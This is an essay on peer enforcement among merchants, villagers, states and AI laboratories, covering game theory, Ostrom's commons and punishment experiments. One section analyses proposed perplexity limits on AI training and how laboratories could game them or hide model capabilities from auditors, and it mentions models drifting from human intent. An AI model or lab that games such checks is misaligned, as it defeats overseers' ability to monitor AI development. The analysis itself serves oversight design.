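# When Powerful Agents Can Hold One Another to the Rules: Peer Enforcement among Merchants, States and AI Systems

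## What peer enforcement is and when it deters

In peer enforcement, agents of similar power watch one another and punish those that break a shared rule, with no ruler, court or police force above them. Medieval merchants refused to deal with a trader who had cheated one of them. States have allied against a neighbour that was growing too strong, and members of price-fixing cartels have punished a firm that secretly undercut the agreed price. Some researchers now propose that AI systems hold one another to rules in the same way. Economists, political scientists and anthropologists have studied the older cases closely, and much of what they found concerns how peer enforcement fails.

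Five flatmates who share a kitchen agree that whoever cooks washes up the same evening. Leaving the pans for somebody else is defection, which means breaking a shared rule for private gain in a way that leaves the others worse off. Monitoring is checking whether anyone has defected, for example by looking in the sink. A dirty pan shows that somebody defected, but not who. Attribution is working out who did it, and with five cooks it is often harder than monitoring. A sanction is a penalty the flatmates impose on the culprit, such as a sharp word, no plate at the next joint dinner or, eventually, a request to move out. When the flatmates do all this themselves, it is peer enforcement. If they call the landlord, who can keep a deposit or end a lease, they are using third-party enforcement, which is enforcement by a body with authority over the parties.

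### Why repetition can replace a ruler

Game theorists study a simplified form of the flatmates' problem called the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Neither has a selfish reason to cooperate if they meet only once, but if they keep meeting, an agent that defects now can lose the other's cooperation later.

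Two agents that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain cooperation if another round is likely enough. Suppose a round gives each agent 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 1 + t, where t is the temptation. After each round, another follows with probability δ. Suppose also that the other agent plays Grim, a strategy of cooperating until the first defection and then defecting forever. Cooperating with it brings an expected total of 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), while defecting brings 1 + t once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile when δ is at least t/(1 + t), which is 1/2 when t = 1 and 3/4 when t = 3.

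The general result is called the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version of it for agents who prefer earlier rewards to later ones. If agents care enough about the future and can see what the others did, then any feasible outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on it can persist as an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour from which no agent gains by departing alone. With more than two agents, the proof needs a further technical assumption. Fear of retaliation by the other agents sustains the equilibrium without a ruler to enforce it.

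Punishers, though, need a reason to punish. The simplest proof has everyone punish a deviator forever, but this may hurt the punishers so much that they would rather not do it. A better design has them punish only long enough to wipe out the deviator's gain, and threatens the same punishment for any punisher who shirks, anyone who fails to punish the shirker, and so on. When agents discount the future, these higher-order punishments may have to become increasingly severe. For groups of three or more, Fudenberg and Maskin avoid this problem by rewarding those who carried out a punishment. They also point out that cooperation fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has future cooperation to lose in that round, so everyone defects. That leaves no cooperation to protect in the round before, so everyone defects then too, and so on back to the first round. They add that real people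 often cooperate in long finite games anyway.

The folk theorem establishes that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but not that agents will choose it, since defecting for ever is also an equilibrium in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled laboratory data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and some 157,000 choices. As subjects gained experience, the share who cooperated on the opening move of a repeated game barely rose where cooperation could be an equilibrium, from 51% in the first game to about 53% by the fifteenth, but fell from 34% to 17% where it could not.

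Cooperation rates vary widely around the average, and much of the variation comes from s, the loss an agent takes by cooperating with a defector. An agent that thinks its partner equally likely to play Grim or to defect throughout should cooperate only if δ is at least (t + s)/(1 + t + s). In one experiment, δ was 0.75, t was 1 and s was 8. Cooperation could be an equilibrium because δ exceeded 0.5, but an agent with those doubts about its partner would have needed a δ of 0.9, and very few subjects cooperated. In another experiment, δ was 0.875 and both t and s were one third, so the same agent would have needed a δ of only 0.4, and cooperation was common. Meeting this stricter condition does not guarantee cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that, where it was met, the cooperation rate was 63% by the fifteenth game.

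Someone or something has to lead the agents to expect the same equilibrium. The economists Bowles and Gintis call this the problem of the missing choreographer. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) raises the possibility that the problem gets harder as groups grow, but he knows of no work that settles the question for repeated games.

### When strangers punish on a victim's behalf

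In the theory described so far, the victim punishes the cheat. But in a market partners change, and the victim may never meet the cheat again. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) extended the theory to this case, in which other agents punish whoever defects against one of them. Kandori showed that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, which the community updates by a fixed procedure. He also gave an example in which cooperation survives even though each agent knows only its own experience.

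Contagion can deter cheating even in that example, where deterrence at first looks impossible. Everybody starts by cooperating, and anyone who meets a single defection defects from then on with every partner. The victim cheats its next partner, that partner cheats the next, and defection spreads until it reaches the people whom the original cheat will meet later. A patient agent anticipates this and does not cheat. For any fixed degree of patience, if the population is large enough, defection reaches those people too late to deter cheating. Yet, as Wolitzky explains, defection spreads exponentially in its early stages, so the patience required rises only slowly with the size of the population.

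Contagion doesn't require anyone to identify the defector, but it harms the innocent along with the guilty, and one stray defection might be enough to wreck the whole community. Ellison argued in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) that contagious punishment can survive small amounts of noise and stay nearly efficient. Wolitzky is less convinced. He argues that once the model allows for a few agents who may be irrational, community enforcement requires sanctions aimed at particular individuals, which depend on a great deal of information and communication. His view seems the safer guide to real communities, which usually contain somebody who defects regardless. He also reports, from work with Takuo Sugaya, that when a group observes behaviour through noise and rewards and punishments fall on all members alike, the patience needed to keep them honest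 rises almost exponentially with the size of the group.

Labels, such as ratings on the auction site eBay, avoid collective punishment. A cheated buyer leaves a bad rating, and strangers who read it take their business elsewhere. eBay's system has had two problems that recur wherever people punish cheats through reputation. First, a trader with a bad reputation could return under a new name, so no sanction could leave a cheat worse off than a newcomer. Communities can respond by making newcomers trade on poor terms at first. Second, when buyers and sellers rated each other, a buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels found strong evidence of such retaliation in eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007. Wolitzky notes that in 2008 eBay moved to a system in which only sellers receive ratings.

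Under some norms, people punish someone for what he did to other members of the group. Bendor and Swistak's *The Evolution of Norms* derives such norms from the choices of boundedly rational agents and shows that, in a large class of evolutionary games, behaviour is not stable without them. Cooperation is easier to sustain in small groups. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation*, where members can observe one another accurately, the threat of exclusion or punishment already strongly supports cooperation.

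### The deterrence condition

An agent that is weighing a violation compares what it would gain with what it expects to lose. Let g be the gain from defecting, q the probability that the peers detect the violation and attribute it to the right agent, m the number of peers who then punish, and h the harm that each of them inflicts. A violator whom the peers catch loses m × h. They catch it with probability q, so the threat deters when

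q × m × h ≥ g.

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, wrote in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* that punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence, and that it must be larger the less certain it is and the longer it takes to arrive. Stigler (1974) calculates in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction is, as a first approximation, an expected punishment of $100. Both were writing about punishment by a state, where a legislator sets the severity. When peers punish, the severity is m × h, and m depends on which peers take part.

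Suppose five agents share a rule, and one of them could gain 12 by breaking it. The other four would detect the violation and trace it to the violator with probability 0.8, and each can inflict a harm of 5 on the violator.

| Situation | q | m | h | Expected loss | Against a gain of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four peers punish | 0.8 | 4 | 5 | 16 | deters |
| One peer stays out | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 12 | breaks even |
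| Two peers stay out | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 8 | fails |
| All four punish, but they identify the violator only half the time | 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 10 | fails |
| All four punish, but the violator can halve the harm | 0.8 | 4 | 2.5 | 8 | fails |

The group can spare only one punisher. With three, the expected loss is 12, which leaves the would-be violator indifferent. With all four punishing, q could fall to 0.6, or the harm from each peer to 3.75, before the threat stopped working. But changes that the threat would survive separately can together defeat it. If q falls to 0.7 while all four punish, the expected loss is 14, which still deters. If one peer also stays out, the expected loss is 10.5, and the agent defects. A violator that can shield itself from half the harm reduces its expected loss as much as if it had persuaded two of the four peers not to punish.

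### What the condition leaves out

Punishing also leaves the punisher worse off, by an amount c. The inequality omits c and takes m as given. Peers who obey the original rule but leave punishment to others, which researchers call second-order free-riding, can reduce m to zero. Even expulsion, which seems to demand little of the punishers, may hurt those who remain. In *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989), the members of a group would rather it not shrink, so their threat to expel someone may not be credible. Ostracism can still promote cooperation in that model, even when the number of rounds is finite.

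The multiplication is also correct only if the harms add up, as fines do. The harms from a boycott may not. If three of four merchants refuse to buy from a cheat but the fourth takes all the goods at the usual price, the cheat loses very little, far less than three quarters of the full penalty.

The product also simplifies how offenders respond to risk, because it implies that doubling the harm exactly offsets halving the chance of being caught. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, which treats offenders as comparing expected benefits and costs, showed that this holds only for those who are indifferent to risk. Offenders who like risk respond more to the probability, while those who dislike it respond more to the penalty. The evidence on crime suggests that probability matters more. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a research summary from the US National Institute of Justice, ranks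 the certainty of being caught as a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, narrows the point to the certainty of apprehension, as opposed to the severity of the consequences. All this evidence comes from people facing police and courts, and it may not carry over to firms or states. If it does, a group that can no longer observe what its members do cannot make up for it by threatening harsher penalties.

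Punishing the innocent also weakens deterrence. Stigler observes that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it narrows the difference between offending and obeying. If a rule-keeper suffers the full sanction with probability r, violating adds only (q − r) × m × h to an agent's expected loss, and the inequality should use that amount. In the five-agent example with all four punishing, an r of 0.2 lowers it from 16 to 12, and an r of 0.3 lowers it to 10. So a group that accuses its members too freely can fail to deter them even if it catches most violators and punishes them at full strength.

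The inequality also does not distinguish small violations from large ones. Stigler points out that a thief who will lose his hand for taking five dollars might as well take $5,000. Similarly, if peers expel members for any breach, the threat of expulsion gives a member who has already committed a minor breach no reason to avoid a major one.

### Six conditions

Together the inequality and its gaps yield six conditions for peer enforcement to work.

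1. The peers see violations and attribute them to the right agent.
2. Enough of them will pay the cost of punishing.
3. They act together, so that a violator cannot deal with them one at a time or find one who will carry on as before.
4. Their combined strength exceeds the violator's. Agents have comparable power, in this sense, when none of them can withstand the coalition that would actually form against it.
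5. Sanctions fall on violators and not on rivals. Misdirected punishment, out of spite, revenge or competition, raises r.
6. The rule covers those it is meant to protect. This protected party may not be among the enforcers at all.

A cartel can satisfy everything on this list except protecting outsiders. Its members watch one another's prices and punish anyone who undercuts the agreed price, and customers pay more when this enforcement works better.

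The designers of the American constitution faced a version of this problem, since they wanted no power above the government that could keep its parts in order. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), which Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written, James Madison proposed that the departments of government keep one another in their places. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. Each department needs the legal means to resist the others, its officers need a personal motive to use them, and the defence has to match the danger of attack. Madison thought the legislature would be the strongest department in a republic, so he proposed dividing it into two branches and suggested that the weak executive might find an ally in the weaker branch.

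An official who blocks a rival to guard his own office does not necessarily protect the public. Madison hoped that private interest would serve as "a centinel over the public rights", but he thought this required two things besides rivalry. The officer's interest has to be tied to the constitutional rights of his post, so that when he defends his own powers he also defends a limit that exists to protect the public. The government also has to depend on the people. Madison called that dependence the primary control and counted rivalry among the "auxiliary precautions". His scheme therefore combines peer enforcement among the departments with control by an electorate.

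Madison also distinguished the oppression of a society by its rulers from the injustice of one part of society towards another. Checks between departments may do little against a majority with a common interest, because that majority can fill every department. A power independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler, could restrain the majority, but Madison thought this remedy precarious because such a power might side with the majority or turn on everyone. He preferred to include so many interests and sects in one republic that an unjust majority would seldom form.

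This remedy can conflict with the need for enforcers to act together, because variety that keeps a predatory coalition from forming can also keep a punishing coalition from forming. Madison argued that in a large and varied republic a majority could seldom unite on any principle other than justice and the general good. If so, variety would mainly prevent bad coalitions. This is a lot to assume about a handful of firms or states. In a group of five, three make a majority, and those three may well share an interest opposed to everybody outside.

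## Seeing a violation: monitoring in shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems

When peers rarely notice violations or cannot trace them to anyone, q is close to zero and peer enforcement deters very little. Much of what researchers know about raising q without much effort or expense comes from studying farmers, herders and fishers.

Economists call a shared pasture, fishing ground or irrigation canal a common-pool resource. Keeping others away is difficult, and whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that users would ruin such a resource unless the state controlled it or private owners divided it up. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, described communities whose pastures and canals had lasted for centuries without either. Their members made the rules,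 watched one another and punished offenders.

### Watchers with a reason to look

On many canals, farmers take turns drawing water. A farmer whose turn is ending would like to keep his gate open a little longer, and the next in line would like to start early. Ostrom pointed out that both are at the canal when either could cheat. Each deters the other, and monitoring takes no extra effort because both had to be there anyway.

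Rotation also makes it clear who broke the rule. Each turn assigns the water to one farmer for a set time, so only that farmer can have overrun it. The next farmer, who loses water to the delay, is already watching and knows whose gate to check. On a canal where everyone draws water at will, the farmers at the far end would notice a shortage, but any of thirty people upstream, or a dry spring, might have caused it.

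Fishers at Alanya, on the Turkish coast, had a similar system for fishing sites. They drew lots for named sites and then moved along by one each day, so that everyone got a fair chance at the best ones. A fisher who found another boat on his site knew at once who had broken the rule. The others had reason to back him, since they would want the same support when their own turns came at the best sites.

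A new technology can hide the conduct again. *Survey data of a traditional communal water irrigation system in Northern Thailand* (Mungsunti, Parton and colleagues, 2022) reports that groundwater pumping now threatens the survival of the *Muang fai*, a communal irrigation system about 700 years old. Pumping would plausibly weaken monitoring, because a farmer with his own well does not wait for a turn and his neighbours have no gate to watch, though the paper does not give this as the reason for the threat.

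Users who could not do all the watching themselves appointed guards. Guards in the Spanish *huertas*, the irrigated farmlands around cities such as Valencia, kept part of the fines they collected. In the Swiss village of Törbel, no villager could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. A local official enforced the limit and kept half of every fine. The cow count also determined each family's share of the summer's cheese, so a family that hid a cow would have received less cheese.

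Paying guards out of fines gives them a reason to look for violations, but also a reason to accuse the innocent, which raises r, the chance that a rule-keeper is sanctioned. In Ostrom's cases, the users could partly remedy this because the guards answered to them. The users could dismiss the guards, and they kept watching both the guards and each other.

Some Dutch villages fined monitors who kept quiet. In 1704 the commoners of Raalterwoold marked out boundaries on their marshland and set a fine of two gold guilders for anyone who grazed sheep or cut sods inside them. A sworn member who failed to report an offence had to pay four times as much, according to records translated in *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021). The larger fine directly penalises second-order free-riding, but somebody still has to find out that the sworn member knew about the offence.

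### Why a first penalty might be light

Ostrom looked for particular rules that all the long-lived communities shared and found none, but she did find eight broader regularities, which she called design principles. Three of them concern detection and punishment.

- **Boundaries.** The limits of the resource are clear, and so is the list of individuals or households with a right to take from it.
- **Monitoring.** Monitors actively check both the condition of the resource and the behaviour of its users. They are users themselves, or are at least partly accountable to the users.
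- **Graduated sanctions.** Users who break the rules are likely to receive penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. The penalties come from other users, from officials accountable to the users, or from both.

Clear boundaries make some violations easier to detect. A stranger's boat is violating the rules wherever it fishes, so nobody has to weigh its catch. This works only if the users can recognise a stranger. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a 2025 review, notes that a group cannot define who belongs to it unless its members know one another.

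The third principle seems to conflict with the deterrence condition, since a light penalty makes h small. In 1806 the same village, Raalterwoold, fined people who took manure from the common 2 guilders for a first offence, 6 for a second and 12 for each later one. Suppose a load was worth 4 guilders to the person who took it, and the others caught him half the time. His expected fine was then 1 guilder for the first offence, 3 for the second and 6 for each later one. Considered separately, each of the first two offences gained him more than the expected fine, but later ones gained him less. A commoner could therefore afford to break such a rule in a bad year, but not to make a habit of it.

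Ostrom thought that the small first fine worked mainly through what people learned from it. Many users will obey a rule as long as they believe that most others do, and they fear being the only honest one. When someone is caught, he learns that the other users are watching, and they learn that cheats do not get away with it. A heavy fine would add little to either lesson. If it fell on someone in unusual trouble, such as a farmer who took water out of turn to save a dying crop, it could make him resentful and less willing to obey in future. A light fine also avoids the problem of Stigler's thief, because it leaves room for heavier penalties for larger offences.

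Mistaken accusations are another reason to start with low penalties. Suppose that on each occasion the group accuses a violator with probability 0.8 and an innocent member with probability 0.2. A single accusation is then four times as likely for the violator. Three accusations in a row have probability 0.512 for a persistent violator and 0.008 for an innocent member, a ratio of 64. Saving the heavy penalty for the third accusation therefore protects innocent members far better than imposing it at the first. This arithmetic assumes that the mistakes are independent. If one neighbour with a grudge makes all three accusations, the repetition is much weaker evidence.

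### Evidence from case studies, trials and archives

Ostrom chose many of her cases because they had lasted, so they cannot show by themselves that monitoring made them last. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás later checked her principles against many more cases. They first assembled 112 studies, and their published review of 2010 covered 91. Each principle on its own correlated significantly with success. In the earlier version, *Design Principles Are Not Blue Prints, but Are They Robust?* (2009), they found no study that was even moderately negative about the principles on empirical grounds. They recommended treating the principles as raising the probability of success rather than guaranteeing it.

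This unanimity may partly reflect which villages researchers visit and write about, since a ruined fishery may have no one to interview and no rules to record. Researchers who look for the items on Ostrom's list may also be more likely to find them. And causation could run the other way, because a community whose forest is doing well can better afford guards.

In *Explaining success and failure in the commons* (2016), Baggio, Barnett and colleagues recoded 69 of the cases. They split Ostrom's eight principles into eleven, as the 2010 review had done, and counted a case as successful only if the resource had not deteriorated and the users showed no serious conflict or distrust. The 39 successful cases had an average of 8.7 of the eleven principles, compared with 4.3 for the 30 failures. The gap is large, but only 27 cases had complete information. The coders could not tell whether graduated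 sanctions existed in 21 of the 69 cases, including 12 of the 20 fisheries.

Baggio and colleagues also conclude that success depends on combinations of principles, and that very little can be learned from the presence or absence of a single one. Monitoring seemed to matter more for resources that stay put, such as forests and irrigation systems, and clear social boundaries more for those that move, such as tuna. This fits the canal example. A stolen tree leaves a stump, but a fisher who finds fewer tuna cannot tell whether a neighbour took them or they swam elsewhere.

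Randomized trials give stronger evidence about cause, although they tested a narrower claim. Researchers in six countries assigned 400 communities to begin monitoring a shared resource and compared them with 347 communities left alone. The resources included forests in Uganda, Liberia and Peru and water in Brazil, Costa Rica and China. Most of the 400 took up regular monitoring within a year. EGAP's *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, a brief from the research network behind the trials, reports that the programme led to modest reductions in resource use and modest gains in users' knowledge and satisfaction.

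Because communities were assigned to monitoring at random, the results cannot be explained by healthier communities being more likely to monitor. They also show that monitoring can help when outsiders introduce it, whereas Ostrom's communities had devised their own. But the trials lasted about a year, and the pooled result averages over rather different programmes, which varied with the resource and the country. The programmes also added monitoring but no new system of fines. Since q is only one factor in the deterrence condition, a modest effect is about what one would expect from raising q alone.

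Archival records offer less support for graduated sanctions. De Moor and colleagues studied the written rules of 24 European commons, which they chose because they had lasted a long time and changed their rules often.

| | Netherlands | Spain | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons studied | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Share of regulatory acts that included a sanction | 42% | 45% | 79% |
| Graduated sanctions | 7% | 1% | 0% |
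| Differentiated sanctions | 1% | 27% | 0% |

A graduated sanction rises with repeated or more serious offences. A differentiated sanction varies with the circumstances or the offender, so the same act might carry a heavier penalty at night than by day. In the Netherlands and Spain, more than half of the regulatory acts included no penalty, and penalties that rose with repetition were rare everywhere. In Coevorden, the Dutch common that used them most, a quarter of these penalties dealt with three urgent matters: unbranded horses, badly buried carcasses, and neglected fences and ditches. Branding matters for monitoring because it lets a herder prove whose animal is on the grass.

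De Moor and colleagues suggest that commoners who ran their own affairs needed fewer sanctions. Dutch users met every year, made the rules themselves and watched one another. In England the manor court had authority over the rules, and the share of rules that carried a penalty rose over time to nearly all of them. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of three countries that differed in many other ways. The archives also record only formal penalties, so they omit a neighbour's scolding, which may have been the first and lightest step on the scale that Ostrom described.

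The case for monitoring is stronger than the case for graduated sanctions, which start with light penalties. Randomized trials support monitoring, though the effects were small. The case for graduated sanctions rests on plausible reasoning and a correlation from data with many gaps, and these sanctions play a smaller part in the longest historical records than in Ostrom's account.

### How far villagers resemble powerful actors

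Several features of village life make peer enforcement easier. Households are roughly equal, so none can defy the rest for long. A family cannot easily move its fields, and the village cannot easily replace the family, so both expect to deal with each other for decades, which means δ is high in repeated-game terms. Most of the conduct also happens outdoors, where it is hard to hide something like a flock of sheep from neighbours. The commoners of Exel, in the Netherlands, had everyone's sheep counted on one appointed day a year.

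Self-governing villagers also get help from higher levels of government. Two of Ostrom's other principles call for outside governments to respect users' right to organise and, for resources that belong to larger systems, for several layers of organisation. Cudney-Bueno and Basurto (2009), in *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management*, argue that a community's control of its fishery is more fragile without links to higher levels of government. Great powers have no government above them, and the largest companies may be able to resist the governments above them.

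The stakes differ too. An extra ten minutes of water does not make a farmer strong enough to ignore next week's fine, so his neighbours can be lenient the first time. A state or a company might gain a lasting lead from a single violation and then be able to ignore the heavier penalties that come later. Dutch commoners seem to have understood a version of this, since they were more likely to attach a sanction to rules about resources under the soil, such as peat, which do not grow back once dug out.

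The idea that a rule can make its own violations visible does carry over. The rotation on Ostrom's canals put the farmer with the most to lose at the place where cheating would happen, so the farmers did not have to be unusually vigilant or public-spirited. Whether a rule among powerful actors can expose violations in the same way depends on what the rule limits and who can observe it.

### A limit that rival laboratories would have to check

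In November 2026 the AI company OpenAI proposed such a rule for itself and its competitors. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for judging progress by a measure called perplexity. He wanted developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross them until people were better at understanding and monitoring what AI systems do.

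Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the correct tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, and one that always gave it 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7, or a perplexity of about 2.

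Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea in a post on 30 November. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories complied or what would happen to one that did not.

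Perplexity scores need adjusting before rivals can compare them. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, cuts text into more tokens per word, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 60 on the same passage. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.6 and 0.4. The second model would seem much closer to the limit although it predicts the passage no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would correct for this. Scores also depend on the text used for the test. OpenAI measured its models on a sample of its own code, according to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, and a rival cannot repeat that test without the sample. Larsen,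 Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts.

Cheating is harder to rule out. Under a limit of this kind, a laboratory that wants to build a stronger model has a reason to make its score look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter. That trick would be obvious, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. A laboratory could change how it splits text into tokens, or train the model to predict something other than the next token, and it might not be clear whether this was cheating or ordinary research.

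Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One was that laboratories could game the measure. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks a laboratory could easily worsen its score without weakening its model.

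Kaplan's other two objections would stand even if every laboratory reported honestly. The first is that perplexity reflects only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows, in which it improves by practising tasks and receiving feedback. By Kaplan's figures, the OpenAI models GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce systems that depart from what people intended.

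Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a limit might miss. Among models whose trained parameters are public, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of those models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading laboratories followed the same pattern, a perfectly enforced limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, particularly once a limit left them only other ways to improve their models.

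The rule at Exel limited how many sheep each commoner kept, and his neighbours could check compliance directly by counting the animals. Perplexity is a less direct measure of what the laboratories want to restrain. It is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, which is itself an imperfect guide to whether people can still control it. The laboratory also calculates the score itself, on a model that its rivals cannot examine. At Törbel a family that understated its herd lost cheese, whereas a laboratory that overstates its perplexity loses very little. Members of a cartel have similar difficulty detecting secret price cuts, since a firm may not charge the price it announces.

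Larsen and colleagues would have auditors go beyond the scores by reading the training code and data, and perhaps training the model a little further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. This comes much closer to observing conduct, but it requires a laboratory to show auditors its most valuable secrets. Pachocki acknowledged that even publishing OpenAI's scores gave competitors a clearer idea of the company's position. The person with the strongest motive to watch a canal gate is already standing beside it, whereas the person with the strongest motive to inspect an AI laboratory works for a rival and is the last one the laboratory would let in. An auditor whom all the laboratories paid and could jointly dismiss would be more like the guards of the *huertas*.

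Larsen and colleagues favour the proposal despite its gaps, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect that others would notice the worst cheating and that laboratories could improve the standard over time. They worry more that, while everyone obeyed the limit, researchers would keep finding better training methods that it barred them from using. A company that then broke the agreement could apply all of them at once. The gain from defecting, g, would therefore grow the longer the limit held, and the detection and punishment that deterred a violation in the first month might no longer be enough by the twelfth.

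## Who pays to punish: experiments on peer sanctions

Good monitoring identifies the rule-breaker, but someone still has to punish them. The punisher gives up time, trade or goodwill, while everyone the rule protects benefits, including those who stood by. Peers are therefore tempted to obey the rule but leave the punishing to others, which is called second-order free-riding.

In the earlier group of five agents, members trace violations with probability 0.8 and can each inflict a harm of 5. Suppose one member has just broken the rule for a gain of 10 and expects as many peers to punish next time as punish now. It stops if three peers punish, because its expected loss is then 12, but carries on if only two do, because the expected loss is then 8. Each peer would lose 6 from a second violation, and a peer that punishes loses 2.

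| Other peers who punish | Result for a peer that punishes | Result for a peer that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | −8 | −6 |
| Two | −2 | −6 |
| Three | −2 | 0 |

A peer gains by punishing only when exactly two others do. In every other case it spends 2 without changing what the offender does. Let p be the probability that its punishment is decisive, b what it saves if the violation does not recur, and c the cost of punishing. A self-interested peer punishes only if

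p × b ≥ c.

Here p must be at least one third. In a large group one peer is rarely decisive, so p is usually small unless the peers can agree beforehand on who will take part.

### One round of the public goods game

Economists use the public goods game to test whether people behave this way. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot, without knowing what the others will do. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, regardless of how many tokens each contributed.

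In a version that the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter used, four players have 20 tokens each, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player. A contributed token returns 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it. A player who contributes x to a pot of X earns 20 − x + 0.4X. Each player earns 32 if everybody contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes. If three players contribute everything and the fourth nothing, the pot of 60 pays 24 to each. The contributors end with 24 and the free-rider with 44, 12 more than if he had also contributed everything.

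The players then see each other's contributions and can assign one another punishment points. Each point removes a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. The first two points a player assigns to somebody cost one token each, and further points cost more.

Suppose the three contributors each assign the free-rider two points. He loses 60% of his 44 tokens and ends with 17.6, less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing. Each punisher pays 2 tokens and ends with 22. If one of them had not punished, the free-rider would still have lost 40% and ended with 26.4, which is also less than 32. That contributor would have kept 24 tokens and benefited from the same deterrence without paying for it.

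The four players had 116 tokens in total before the punishment and 83.6 after it, barely more than the 80 they would have had if nobody had contributed. Punishment on this scale raises the group's earnings only if it changes behaviour for several rounds. Contributions and net earnings can therefore move in opposite directions, and reporting only contributions may make punishment look better than it was.

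### People punish even when it cannot pay

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran the game with 112 students, who played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in one group, while others joined a new group every round. The screen listed the other players in random order, so nobody could track one person's record. All the students knew when each set of ten rounds would end. Selfish players would therefore not punish in the last round and, reasoning backward from there, would not punish or contribute in any earlier round either.

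The students did both. These are their average contributions, out of 20 tokens:

| | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| New group each round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the players in fixed groups contributed everything, while in the last round without it, 53% of the same people contributed nothing. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the usual decline in contributions to people who are willing to contribute if others do, but want to contribute slightly less than the average, which pulls the average down. Punishment counteracts this. When players in fixed groups punished somebody for holding tokens back, that player contributed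 more in the next round 89% of the time.

Earnings took longer to recover. In the first round, groups earned roughly 40% less with punishment than without it. Fixed groups earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, and changing groups from the ninth. By the last round, the gains were about 20% for fixed groups and 10% for changing groups.

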